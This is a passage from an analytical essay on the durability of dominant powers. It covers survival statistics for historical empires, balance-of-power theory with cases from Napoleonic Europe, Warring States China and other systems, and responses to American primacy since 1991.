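During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with one superpower could often turn to the other. With only one great power left, a small state on bad terms with it has no comparable protector. The small state also cannot be sure what the great power intends, so it has good reason to seek better weapons, perhaps nuclear ones. The great power then has a reason to attack before the small state gets them. This can happen even if the great power only wants to keep things as they are.

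Monteiro calculates that great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war with other states from 1816 to 1945, 16 per cent from 1946 to 1989, and 59 per cent from 1990 to 2011. The last figure is based on one country and four wars, and eleven of its thirteen war years come from Afghanistan. The measure also counts a year of that war the same as a year of the Second World War. Monteiro says that the last period is too short for a proper test. Still, the figures show that a state without a rival can spend much of its time fighting.

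Monteiro is more hopeful about how long one power can stay dominant. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, he argues that this depends on how destructive a great-power war is expected to be and on how the leader treats other countries' economic growth. A rising state with nuclear weapons can already deter an attack, so it may see little point in paying for forces to match the leader's. It has more reason to do so if the leader tries to hold back its economy. Monteiro therefore advises the United States to defend the existing order by force but let other major powers grow, even if one of them eventually has the larger economy.

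This advice conflicts with the idea of stopping rivals early, because economic pressure that delays a challenger may also lead it to arm. Monteiro's kind of dominance is narrower than the kind Gilpin and Organski wrote about, because a state could keep it after losing first place in the world economy.

### Predictions

On this view, opposition should weaken as a leader's advantage grows and return as it shrinks, whereas balance-of-power theory predicts that a growing advantage will provoke more opposition. It would count against the view if several major powers raised their military spending, or made binding commitments to fight together, while the leader was still far ahead. Brooks and Wohlforth reasonably exclude joint declarations that require nothing of the states that make them. But the political scientist Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, objects that the absence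 of new great powers does not prove that no state is balancing. States may be trying and not yet succeeding, so a test has to examine their efforts as well as the results.

The gap should also stay wide. Wohlforth wrote in 1999 that no state would be able to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for "many decades". If a challenger caught up in a few decades, that would be strong evidence against this prediction, particularly if the leader had made no unusual mistakes.

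Weaker states should also mostly side with the leader. Their support is good evidence only if they had a realistic alternative, since a state may join out of fear and leave as soon as it is safe. If allies desert while the leader is as strong as ever, Ikenberry can attribute this to the leader breaking its promises, but Wohlforth cannot easily explain it.

All these tests need a threshold, and Brooks and Wohlforth do not give a precise one. Without it, a defender of their theory can explain away any successful coalition by saying that the leader was not quite strong enough. Researchers would have to choose a figure before looking at the cases, such as half of the major powers' combined military spending, and then check whether opposition falls away above it.

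In 1999, Wohlforth worried most that the United States might withdraw from world affairs, ending its dominance without a hostile coalition or a successful challenger. Monteiro suggests that wars against minor powers could lead to such a withdrawal by using up the leader's resources and turning its public against the policy. Dominance would then have undermined itself, even though no rival had come close to matching the leader.

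## How long empires have lasted, and whether they grow fragile with age

An empire should be more likely to fall at age 300 than at 50 if dominance undermines itself, and less likely if each gain makes the next one easier. Researchers have tried to find out which is true by collecting the dates of hundreds of empires and states and analysing how the risk of ending changes with age, much as insurers do for human deaths.

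### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance that a state which has survived so far ends in the next period. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years, which is why few people live past 100. A survival curve shows the same information as the share of a group that still exists at each age.

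If the hazard rate never changes, the survival curve falls by the same proportion in every century. A group that loses half its members in its first 200 years loses half of the remainder in the next 200, and so on. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. They also call it memoryless, because knowing how old an empire is doesn't help anyone predict when it will end. (The reigns of individual Chinese emperors followed the same pattern, as Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found.)

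### Three counts

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, analysed 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, so he concluded that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age.

Ciliberti did the same analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found the same shape with a longer average. The mean was 298 years and the median 210. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of about 207. He also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed curve and the theoretical one. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that exponential lifespans would produce a gap at least this large in 71 per cent of samples. As he notes, this fails to reject the exponential model but doesn't prove it. The standard version of the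 test also rejects the model too rarely when the researcher takes the theoretical mean from the same data, as he did.

A mean lifespan of 298 years implies that an empire has about a 1 in 298 chance of ending each year, or a third of one per cent. The chance of surviving another t years is then e^(−t/298), whatever the empire's age. An empire therefore has a 71 per cent chance of lasting another century, whether it is new or already nine centuries old, and a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years.

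Among 168 empires, about six should therefore last at least a thousand years. Ciliberti names five that did: the Pandyan dynasty of south India, Elam in what is now Iran, Rome, Byzantium and Venice. He gives Rome and Byzantium just over a millennium each here, but he says his database joins them, which would reduce the count to four. Either count is close to six. The formula fits the longest-lived empires less well. It predicts only about 0.2 empires lasting 2,000 years in a sample of this size, and the Pandyans and Elam each lasted around that long, though two cases with disputable dates are weak evidence against the formula.

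*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result. Among 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after formation and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a second database, Seshat, which covered 291 polities. On this account, young states have some protection that they lose as they age.

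| Study | Sample | Typical lifespan | Risk of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Mean about 220 years | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires, past 5,000 years | Mean 298 years, median 210 | Constant |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states, 2000 BCE to 1800 CE | About 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then constant |

The three studies disagree about young empires, but all find a roughly constant risk of ending after the age of 200, so none supports the idea that a 600-year-old empire is frailer than a 300-year-old one.

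### Missing states and disputed dates

The databases may omit many short-lived states. In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, Wand (2024) points out that a state that collapsed within a few years left little for archaeologists to find. Historians may also class such a state as an uprising or an interlude, as they might England's eleven-year republican Commonwealth. Seshat mostly samples at hundred-year intervals, so it could miss a state that existed only between two sampling dates.

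Wand therefore kept the hazard constant and assumed that a state's chance of entering the database grows with its lifespan. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, the true hazard is 0.5 per cent a year, and a state that lasted t years has a 1 − e^(−t/100) chance of inclusion.

| Age in years | Chance of inclusion for a state that ended at this age | True annual hazard | Apparent annual hazard |
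|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

In this example, a third of all states are missing. The rest seem to grow more fragile for two centuries before their fragility levels off, although none of them aged. On the real data, Wand's model fitted almost as well as the one that assumes ageing, with a negligible difference for the main database and a slightly larger one for Seshat.

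Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues. His explanation also holds only if the databases are missing many of the states that lasted about a century, more than a third of them in the example above. That is more plausible for small kingdoms in the second millennium BCE than for large empires.

Arbesman's data have a similar gap. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints his list, in which only one of the 41 empires lasted less than fifty years. An exponential distribution with his mean would have about eight that short. Ciliberti's list does include very short-lived cases, such as the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, so it is the best evidence of the three against the idea that empires rarely fall when young. But historians remember both mainly for the wars they started, and may well have forgotten short-lived empires that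 were more peaceful.

The studies also date the same empires differently. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's list and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Byzantium lasts over a millennium in Ciliberti's list but only 350 years in Arbesman's, which seems to count each empire from what it calls "adulthood" and to end Byzantium long before Constantinople fell in 1453. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes building the main database that Scheffer and colleagues used. He excluded thirty polities, including Elam and Venice, because their dates or their statehood were too uncertain. Elam and Venice are two of the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's list.

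In Kemp's database, a state can end through full collapse, a change of dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp and Ciliberti both list Chinese dynasties separately. The upper limit of about 300 years that Chi Xu, a co-author of the 2023 study, described to Washington State University is therefore a limit on how long ruling families last. If Rome were also counted by dynasty, the Roman Empire would have ended in 68 CE, when Nero, the last emperor of Augustus's family, killed himself.

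The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute, also has a stricter version of Kemp's database, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as the Byzantine Empire, which lost Constantinople to Crusaders in 1204 and recovered it in 1261, but had a court ruling from Nicaea in between. The centre also lists 59 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres, which could be a good test of Wand's explanation. Historians are unlikely to have overlooked many empires of that size, so if risk rises with age among them too, missing states probably don't explain the rise.

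Studies of things other than states have found different patterns. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, found that most civilisations survived to a fairly advanced age and then ended at similar ages, much as humans do. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in modern Africa, found that in many countries the risk of political change was high at first, then low, then high again. The high initial risk is the opposite of an early period of low risk, though a change of regime is a much smaller event than the end of a state.

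### Ending while still large

Ciliberti also measured the size of empires at each stage of their lives by counting how many of today's countries they covered. On average, they began at about two-thirds of their maximum size, grew until they were about 80 per cent of the way through their lives, and then shrank somewhat. Those that lasted less than three centuries did not shrink. Even the long-lived ones were close to their lifetime average size when they ended.

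He infers that rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, brought down the large empires. Size alone can't show this, because the Soviet Union was still huge at the start of 1991, and no invader or natural disaster ended it.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, describe how an empire could collapse from within while it still looked strong. In their mathematical model, factions choose between accepting the current order and rebelling at some loss to themselves. A little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but it can trigger a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up, so the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and could only test how the model responded to changes in its assumptions, so their work shows that such collapses are possible but not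 how common they were.

### Why states might age

Scheffer and colleagues suggest several causes of ageing: environmental damage, growing inequality, institutions that let a few people extract wealth from the rest, and increasing complexity, which the archaeologist Joseph Tainter has stressed. They do not test any of these causes statistically. Tim Kohler, a co-author, argues that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that whether a society survives them depends on its internal condition.

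Demographic-structural theory is the most detailed account of how this condition could worsen. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it to explain early modern revolutions, and Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov applied it to a wider range of agrarian states. The theory starts from a long period of peace, when population grows faster than farmland. Rents rise and wages fall, so landowners prosper and their families multiply, while ordinary people get poorer. The government has more people to satisfy, but its revenue lags behind its costs.

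Eventually there are far more claimants than elite positions. If there is one claimant for every post at first, and the number of claimants grows by 1 per cent a year while the number of posts stays the same, there are two claimants for every post after 70 years and four after 140. The losers have money, education and often armed followers, so they can form factions and recruit among the discontented poor. The civil wars that follow kill or ruin enough of the elite for the survivors to cooperate again, and then the number of claimants starts to grow again.

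If this is right, the danger depends more on the time since a state's last crisis than on its age. A state that survives a crisis is, in this respect, like a young one. That might explain why risk stops rising after two centuries, but Scheffer and colleagues' results don't distinguish states that had recently been through such a crisis from those that hadn't.

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) built the theory into a computer simulation of Europe, Asia and Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each state has farmers and a warrior elite. The warriors conquer neighbouring regions until strong rivals, poor land or the difficulty of supplying distant troops stops them, but their numbers keep growing. When the warriors in any region reach 85 per cent of the number that region can support, the state splits in two and a civil war begins.

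In simulations, small states that start alone in large plains last about 500 years before they split. Their successors last only about 200, because they start with larger populations and reach the limit sooner. Across 32 runs, 30 per cent of all states collapsed this way, and other states annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed internally, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them.

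The simulation accounts for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states existed over those three thousand years. This is a good match but weak evidence for the theory's account of collapse, because Bennett assumed that too many warriors cause collapse when he wrote the 85 per cent threshold into the model. An earlier model by Turchin and colleagues had no such mechanism. Its states gained and lost cooperative traits partly at random, and it still accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variation. Bennett objects that it also produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that are absent from the historical record. Even so, models with very different causes of collapse can match the locations of large states almost equally well.

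Bennett's simulation also wrongly produces a few very large states in Europe and south Asia after 500 CE, when there were many smaller ones. It leaves out plagues and the possibility of steppe nomads conquering and ruling farming states, as the Mongols did in China.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This objection applies to Bennett's simulation, because he had to enter by hand when horse cavalry, efficient desert transport and better farming appeared in each region. When he delayed the military use of camels by 300 years, the simulated states spread more slowly into Europe and India.

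### Base rates and causes

A base rate, meaning how often something happens in a large group, is a sensible starting estimate for an empire we know nothing else about, but it is much less useful for working out why empires end.

The trouble arises partly because the group mixes strong and weak states. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.2 per cent. The hazard for the whole group starts at 0.6 per cent. By the age of 200 it has fallen to about 0.33 per cent because most of the fragile states have gone, although no state has become stronger. If every state grew weaker with age, this sorting could offset the effect and make the group's hazard look constant. Arbesman's and Ciliberti's results are therefore compatible with states growing weaker with age.

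The levelling-off is just as ambiguous. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the 2023 study, said that some societies lasted much longer than others because they came through crises and reinvented themselves. A plateau can also appear without any reinvention. *Explaining mortality rate plateaus* (Weitz and Fraser, 2001) modelled organisms whose vitality follows a random walk with a steady drift, and which die when it reaches a fixed limit. The death rate levelled off as a general consequence of this process.

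A constant hazard also doesn't show that the causes came from outside. Ciliberti mentions the "Red Queen" explanation, which biologists first proposed for the extinction of species. In this explanation, an empire learns and improves as it ages, but its rivals adapt too, so it becomes no safer.

If internal collapse accounted for 30 per cent of endings, as in Bennett's simulation, preventing it entirely would cut an empire's annual risk of ending from 0.34 to 0.23 per cent. The mean lifespan would rise from 298 to 426 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years from 3.5 to 9.5 per cent. This assumes that the empires saved from collapse would face only the usual risk of conquest. The gain would be smaller if they remained weak and their neighbours soon conquered them.

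Finally, the past rates come from a world with far more states. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimated that over five thousand years the effective number of separate political entities fell from close to a million to 24 when measured by territory, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. Most empires in these databases faced many more potential conquerors than a modern great power does, and none faced nuclear weapons until the twentieth century.

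## Whether other states combine against the strongest

Most dominant states have had neighbours that together could have beaten them. Balance-of-power theorists argue that the neighbours sooner or later combine, so no state can dominate a system of independent states for long. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy on two ways an expansionist state can be prevented from dominating: it holds back because it expects a coalition, or it attacks and loses to one. The first is hard to study because the coalition never has to form.

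Stephen Walt, another political scientist, amended the theory in the 1980s. *Bandwagoning for Profit* summarises his argument that states respond to threats more than to power itself, and that the threat a state poses depends on its total strength, its closeness, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. This helps explain why the coalitions against Germany in the two world wars grew much larger than they needed to be. It also explains why most of western Europe sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was the weaker of the two but had an army in the middle of Germany.

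### Why coalitions form late

Each threatened state would rather leave the fighting to the others, which political scientists call buck-passing. Hui lists other ways to avoid fighting the leader. A state can declare neutrality, keep its distance from the leader's next victim, make concessions, join the leader or submit.

States that delay can lose even if they all eventually agree to fight. Suppose a leader has a strength of 100 and its four neighbours have 40 each. Any three neighbours could beat it together, so the leader is safe only while at least two stay out. If it conquers one neighbour and gains 30 from the conquest, its strength of 130 exceeds the remaining three neighbours' combined 120.

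Some states also don't want to stop the leading state. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller argues that theorists had wrongly treated balancing against a strong state and bandwagoning, or joining it, as two ways to seek safety. He writes that states usually balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get something they want. The Soviet Union's pact with Germany in August 1939 served both purposes, since it postponed a war and gave Stalin eastern Poland.

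States may also be unsure whether a threat exists. Robert Kaufman considered the 1930s an easy test that Walt's theory failed, because the democracies responded slowly even though Hitler had given ample warning. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. This reply is fair to those governments, but if states balance only against threats they have recognised, an ambitious ruler who hides his aims can gain several years.

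Buck-passing should be hardest when there are only three great powers, because each of the two weaker powers has nobody else to leave the work to. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) finds that the weaker two usually ally against the strongest in such systems, and that these systems are more prone to war than those with two great powers or with many.

### Europe's coalitions

European history supplied most of the evidence for the theory. In 1519 Charles V, a Habsburg who already ruled Spain and the Low Countries, was elected Holy Roman Emperor. France fought him repeatedly and allied with the Ottoman sultan against him, and England changed sides more than once. The Habsburgs remained the strongest family in Europe until France, Sweden and the Dutch Republic wore them down in the Thirty Years War, which ended in 1648.

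France was the next state to alarm its neighbours. When Louis XIV invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, England was on his side. By 1689 England, the Dutch and Austria were fighting him together, and they did so again from 1701 to 1713.

Revolutionary France went to war with Austria in April 1792. Europe's four other great powers, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, were not all at war with France at the same time until August 1813, more than twenty-one years later.

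| Main years | Great powers fighting France | Great powers that stayed out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain | Russia | Prussia made peace in 1795 and Austria in 1797 |
| 1799–1801 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Russia withdrew and Austria lost |
| 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Austria made peace after Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria | Prussia lost and Russia changed sides |
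| 1809 | Britain, Austria | Prussia, Russia | Austria lost |
| 1813–14 | All four | None | Napoleon abdicated |

Every great power except Britain also spent some time on Napoleon's side. Russia became his ally in 1807, the Austrian emperor gave him a daughter in marriage in 1810, and both Austria and Prussia sent troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812.

The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo concluded from this record that Europe did not really balance against Napoleon until he had lost an army in Russia, although his opponents had more resources than he did all along. Whiteneck (2001) disputes this in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*. He argues that the French threat began before Napoleon, so the count should start with the coalition of 1793. In his view, governments that later served Napoleon did so because of threats and defeats, rather than choosing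 to join him for profit. He also credits Britain with leading five coalitions, paying for allied armies and posing little threat to territory on the continent.

Whiteneck is persuasive about Austria, which fought France in four wars before 1810 and lost all of them. Prussia fits his account less well. It stayed neutral for a decade after 1795 and then accepted Hanover, which belonged to the British king, from Napoleon. French troops had not yet beaten Prussia. Its government had concluded that neutrality was safer and Hanover was worth having. Within a year Prussia was at war with France almost alone on land, because Austria had already lost and Russian help was still far away.

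The difficulty came largely from each ally's fear that the others would make a separate peace. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, the four powers promised not to. Each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain also promised a subsidy of £5 million for the other three to share. As in Kindleberger's account of financial order, one rich member paid for much of what the rest needed.

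Napoleon's ambition also helped unite the other powers against France. *Bandwagoning for Profit* records him saying in 1811 that he would be master of the world in five years and had only Russia left to crush. Lazare Carnot, who organised the armies of the Revolution, had warned in 1794 that further expansion would weaken France and lead to endless war. If France had stopped at its gains of the 1790s, it might never have faced all four powers at once.

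Germany's enemies combined faster in the First World War than in the Second. By 1914 France and Russia had been allies for twenty years, and Britain joined them in the first week of the war. In the Second World War, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were not all fighting Germany until December 1941, when Germany had already conquered France and most of the rest of the continent. Even then, the Soviets were fighting because Germany had invaded them, and the Americans entered the war against Germany when Germany declared war on them.

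In all these cases a coalition stopped the strongest land power. But Napoleon and Hitler each overran most of the continent first, and their opponents won because Britain, Russia and (against Hitler) the United States were too large or too far away to conquer.

### Armies alarm more than navies

Britain led the world at sea for most of the two centuries before 1914, and Europe never formed a coalition against it like the one that beat Napoleon. Levy and his colleague William Thompson examined this contrast in two statistical studies. The earlier one covers Europe, where the leading power is the one with the greatest strength on land. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) report that it found great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

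In their second study, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson examined alliances in the global maritime system over the past five centuries. They found that great powers formed fewer and smaller alliances against the leading sea power as naval strength became more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leader more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that governments most fear losing territory or being overthrown. Only a large army can cross a border, occupy a country and replace its rulers. Leading sea powers usually have small armies and want access to markets, and Levy and Thompson argue that other states resent unfair terms of trade much less than they fear invasion. They add that continental states often want the sea power's help against a neighbour. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell gave a similar reason why the world feared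 German militarism but not British "marinism".

Rivals may also leave the leading sea power alone partly because they can't afford to compete. *Sea Power*, an economic study that combines a formal model with data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, finds that naval power is more concentrated than land power. It attributes this to high fixed costs, since a state must pay for dockyards, designers and expensive ships before it has a useful fleet. A count of alliances can't easily distinguish states that felt safe from those that had given up competing.

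The political scientist David Blagden raised two objections in 2011. One is that water made it hard for Britain and the United States to invade others and for others to attack them, so geography could explain what Levy and Thompson attribute to sea power. The other is that states can balance by arming themselves, which a count of alliances leaves out. Germany found no great power willing to join it against the Royal Navy before 1914, but it began building a battle fleet in 1898.

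The Dutch Republic led at sea for much of the seventeenth century but had land borders, so it is a useful check on the first objection. In 1672 France and England attacked it together, which fits Blagden's view that a sea power is in more danger when it isn't surrounded by water. But within two years England had made peace, and Austria and Spain had joined the Dutch against France. The other powers evidently thought the French army was the greater danger, as Levy and Thompson would expect.

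Blagden's point about arming is harder to answer. Levy and Thompson can reply that states arm for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which build-ups are aimed at the leader, whereas an alliance usually has an identifiable target. That is a good reason to study alliances separately, but the rarity of alliances against a sea power doesn't show that other states accept its dominance.

The American War of Independence was one exception to the pattern. France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain, and no other great power helped Britain. It lost thirteen colonies but kept its navy and most of its empire. Britain had won much overseas territory in the previous war, so this coalition formed against a sea power that had recently behaved more like a land power.

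### When one state wins

Europe may be an unusual place to test the theory. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out that scholars had built it from modern European evidence and had never examined it systematically elsewhere. (Wohlforth also proposed the theory that a large enough lead discourages opposition.) Their book contains eight case studies, two of them on Rome, and they conclude that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much of the conventional wisdom. The table gives the broad outcome in each system.

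| System | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia, fifth century BCE | An alliance of Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion |
| Northern India, about 600–232 BCE | The kingdom of Magadha absorbed its rivals, and its Maurya dynasty ruled most of the subcontinent |
| China, 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered every other state |
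| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome became dominant |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 CE | China was the strongest state for most of the period and rarely faced a coalition |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |

One power came to dominate six of the seven systems. The Greek cities were the exception, but only until Macedon subdued them in 338 BCE. Even against Persia, Thebes and many other Greek cities had sided with the invader instead of joining the alliance.

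However, the tally overstates how easily states achieve dominance. The editors did not choose the cases at random, and several of the periods end at or near the peak of dominance. The Indian case ends with the emperor Ashoka's death in 232 BCE, about fifty years before his empire fell. A similar study of Europe that ended in 1812 would have counted Napoleon as a success.

States in these systems often tried to balance against the strongest, but they had difficulty keeping a coalition together for longer than one emergency. In 853 BCE Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller kingdoms fought the Assyrian king at Qarqar in Syria and apparently halted his advance, but their alliance later broke up and Assyria beat its members separately.

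Balancing can also create the next dominant power. Around 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamon, frightened by the ambitions of Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom, asked Rome for help. Rome defeated Macedon and the Seleucids within little more than a decade, and within a few decades no Greek state could safely defy Rome. In Mexico the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spaniards in 1519 and supplied many of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital. In both cases weaker states defeated stronger neighbours with the help of an outsider they could not control afterwards.

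### How Qin divided its rivals

Hui compares early modern Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BCE. Both had many independent states, frequent wars and shifting alliances, but Europe stayed divided while China was unified. She objects to theories that treat the European result as normal, because they study what checks a would-be conqueror and neglect how it can respond. It can divide its opponents, deceive or terrorise them, and reform its own government to draw more strength from its people.

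From 356 BCE, Shang Yang, a minister of Qin in the far west of the Chinese states, registered the state's households, taxed them directly, and awarded rank and land to soldiers by the number of enemy heads they took. Hui argues that such reforms enlarge the army, and that a government with good officials can also supply distant campaigns and extract revenue from conquered people, so each conquest adds more to its strength. Such a government also depends less on allies, so it doesn't have to share the spoils with them.

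Qin's rivals knew the danger, and in 318 BCE five states announced a joint attack, but Chu and Yan contributed little and Qin beat the other three. Five years later Qin's minister Zhang Yi went to Chu, which was allied with Qi, the strongest state in the east. According to the historian Sima Qian, Zhang Yi offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about 400 metres) if he broke with Qi. The king did so, and Zhang Yi then claimed to have promised only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin alone and lost. Sima Qian wrote two centuries later and liked dramatic stories, so the details are doubtful, but Chu did break with Qi and lose the war.

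Qin, Qi and Chu were probably the three strongest states of the time, so Chu's choice went against the pattern Motin finds. The most successful coalition of the period was against Qi. After Qi annexed the smaller state of Song, five states including Qin invaded Qi in 284 BCE and overran almost all of it. Qi recovered its territory a few years later but not its former strength, so the other states had removed the best available leader of a coalition against Qin.

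Even then Qin's victory wasn't certain. It destroyed Zhao's army at Changping in 260 BCE, after Qi had refused to send that army grain. But when Qin besieged Zhao's capital, armies from Wei and Chu drove the besiegers away in 257. Another coalition beat Qin ten years later. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a time. Qi, the farthest away, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, and then surrendered.

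European rulers tended to raise money and soldiers in ways that worked quickly but left them weaker later. Hui describes how they hired mercenary companies, borrowed from international financiers and sold offices to people who expected to profit from them. This fits with France coming closest to dominating Europe after the Revolution had ended the sale of offices and introduced mass conscription. But Napoleon still needed foreign contingents, and Austria and Prussia could withdraw theirs when he was losing.

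Qin and Napoleon also faced different geography. All of Qin's rivals were within reach of its armies, and no rich outside power paid them to keep fighting. Napoleon could neither cross the Channel nor hold Moscow. Hui stresses strategy, and coalitions did beat Qin in 257 and 247 BCE, which supports her. But a coalition has to succeed nearly every time if all its members can be conquered. Britain could lose its continental allies repeatedly and still form new coalitions.

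A coalition therefore has better prospects if the leader threatens its neighbours' territory, if those neighbours act before its conquests have made it stronger than all of them, and if at least one member is out of its reach and rich enough to support the rest. Its prospects are worse if the leader can bargain separately with its opponents and keep control of what it conquers. Balance-of-power theory works fairly well in Europe because the favourable conditions often held there, but there is no good reason to treat it as a general law.

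### The United States since 1991

After the Soviet Union dissolved, no group of great powers formed a military alliance against the United States, though many governments disliked its position. As Kaufman and colleagues note, the French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centers of power. Yet France remained an American ally and rejoined NATO's military command in 2009.

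Levy and Thompson are not puzzled that other states haven't combined against the United States, because it is the leading sea power and has little interest in other great powers' territory. The United States only partly fits this description, because it has kept large ground forces in Europe and South Korea for decades, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq and replaced the government. The distinction between a maritime and a territorial power did little to reassure small states on bad terms with Washington.

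The invasion of Iraq led some scholars to argue that balancing had taken a milder form. In 2005, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul called it "soft balancing", meaning measures short of a military alliance that make it harder for the strongest state to act alone. For example, France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that "soft balancing" was a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction.

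Lieber and Alexander have the stronger argument. Allies also obstructed American policy during the Cold War, when nobody thought France was balancing against the United States, and a definition of balancing that covers every disagreement can't be tested. The opposition also failed to prevent the war and raised its cost only modestly. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon sees no objection in principle to counting non-military forms of balancing, but he advises against the labels "hard" and "soft". He thinks that even a broader definition cannot reconcile balance-of-power theory with the growing evidence against it.

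China's and Russia's conduct is better evidence of balancing. China's economy has grown enough to support a very large military, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China spent about $314 billion on its armed forces in 2024, compared with $997 billion for the United States. The Pentagon estimated that China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Much of what China has bought, such as missiles that can hit aircraft carriers, is mainly useful against the United States and its allies. This buildup is internal balancing, and it began while the American lead was still large.

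Russia and China have also moved closer. They declared a friendship with "no limits" in February 2022, days before Russia invaded Ukraine, and China has since bought Russian oil and sold Russia parts it needs for weapons. But China has not promised to fight for Russia, as North Korea did when it signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. North Korea has also sent soldiers to the war.

Russia's government apparently considers American power in Europe a more urgent problem than China, which has a long land border with Russia, many more people and a far larger economy. If governments feared neighbouring armies most, Russia would be looking for help against China. Defense Priorities (2024), an American research group that favours a smaller military role abroad, argues that Washington's pursuit of primacy brings its adversaries together and discourages its allies from defending themselves.

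The second half of that claim has some support in Europe. The Quincy Institute's *Why Europe Can't Get Its Military Act Together* (2024) notes that Europe might need ten years or more to build enough forces of its own, which is why the firmest supporters of the Atlantic alliance want the Americans to stay. In 2014 only three NATO members spent at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence. By 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach that level, and its members set a target of 5 per cent by 2035 at a summit in The Hague that June, including 1.5 per cent for related items such as infrastructure. They were arming mainly against Russia, and President Trump had demanded the increase, but an ally that can defend itself against Russia can also more easily refuse an American request.

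American allies did little to combine against the United States over trade. When Trump raised tariffs on nearly every country in 2025, Japan, the European Union and South Korea negotiated separately, and each accepted a general rate of 15 per cent. China retaliated, restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American factories need, and obtained a truce in the autumn. The allies' combined economy was larger than China's, but they depended on American protection, and each had reason to fear that the others would settle first.

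They behaved differently in January 2026, when Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory. The eight, which had sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland, issued a joint statement, and the European Union discussed retaliation. Trump dropped the threat within days. Financial markets had also fallen, so it is hard to know how much the united response mattered. Still, the same governments that had bargained separately over tariffs stood together when the dispute was about land, as Levy and Thompson would expect.

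## Whether holding territory comes to cost more than it yields

A state that no coalition defeats still has to guard and govern what it holds. Gilpin expected its later conquests to be poorer or farther away than its first. Distant garrisons are also harder to supply and wait longer for orders, so the next province can cost more than it yields.

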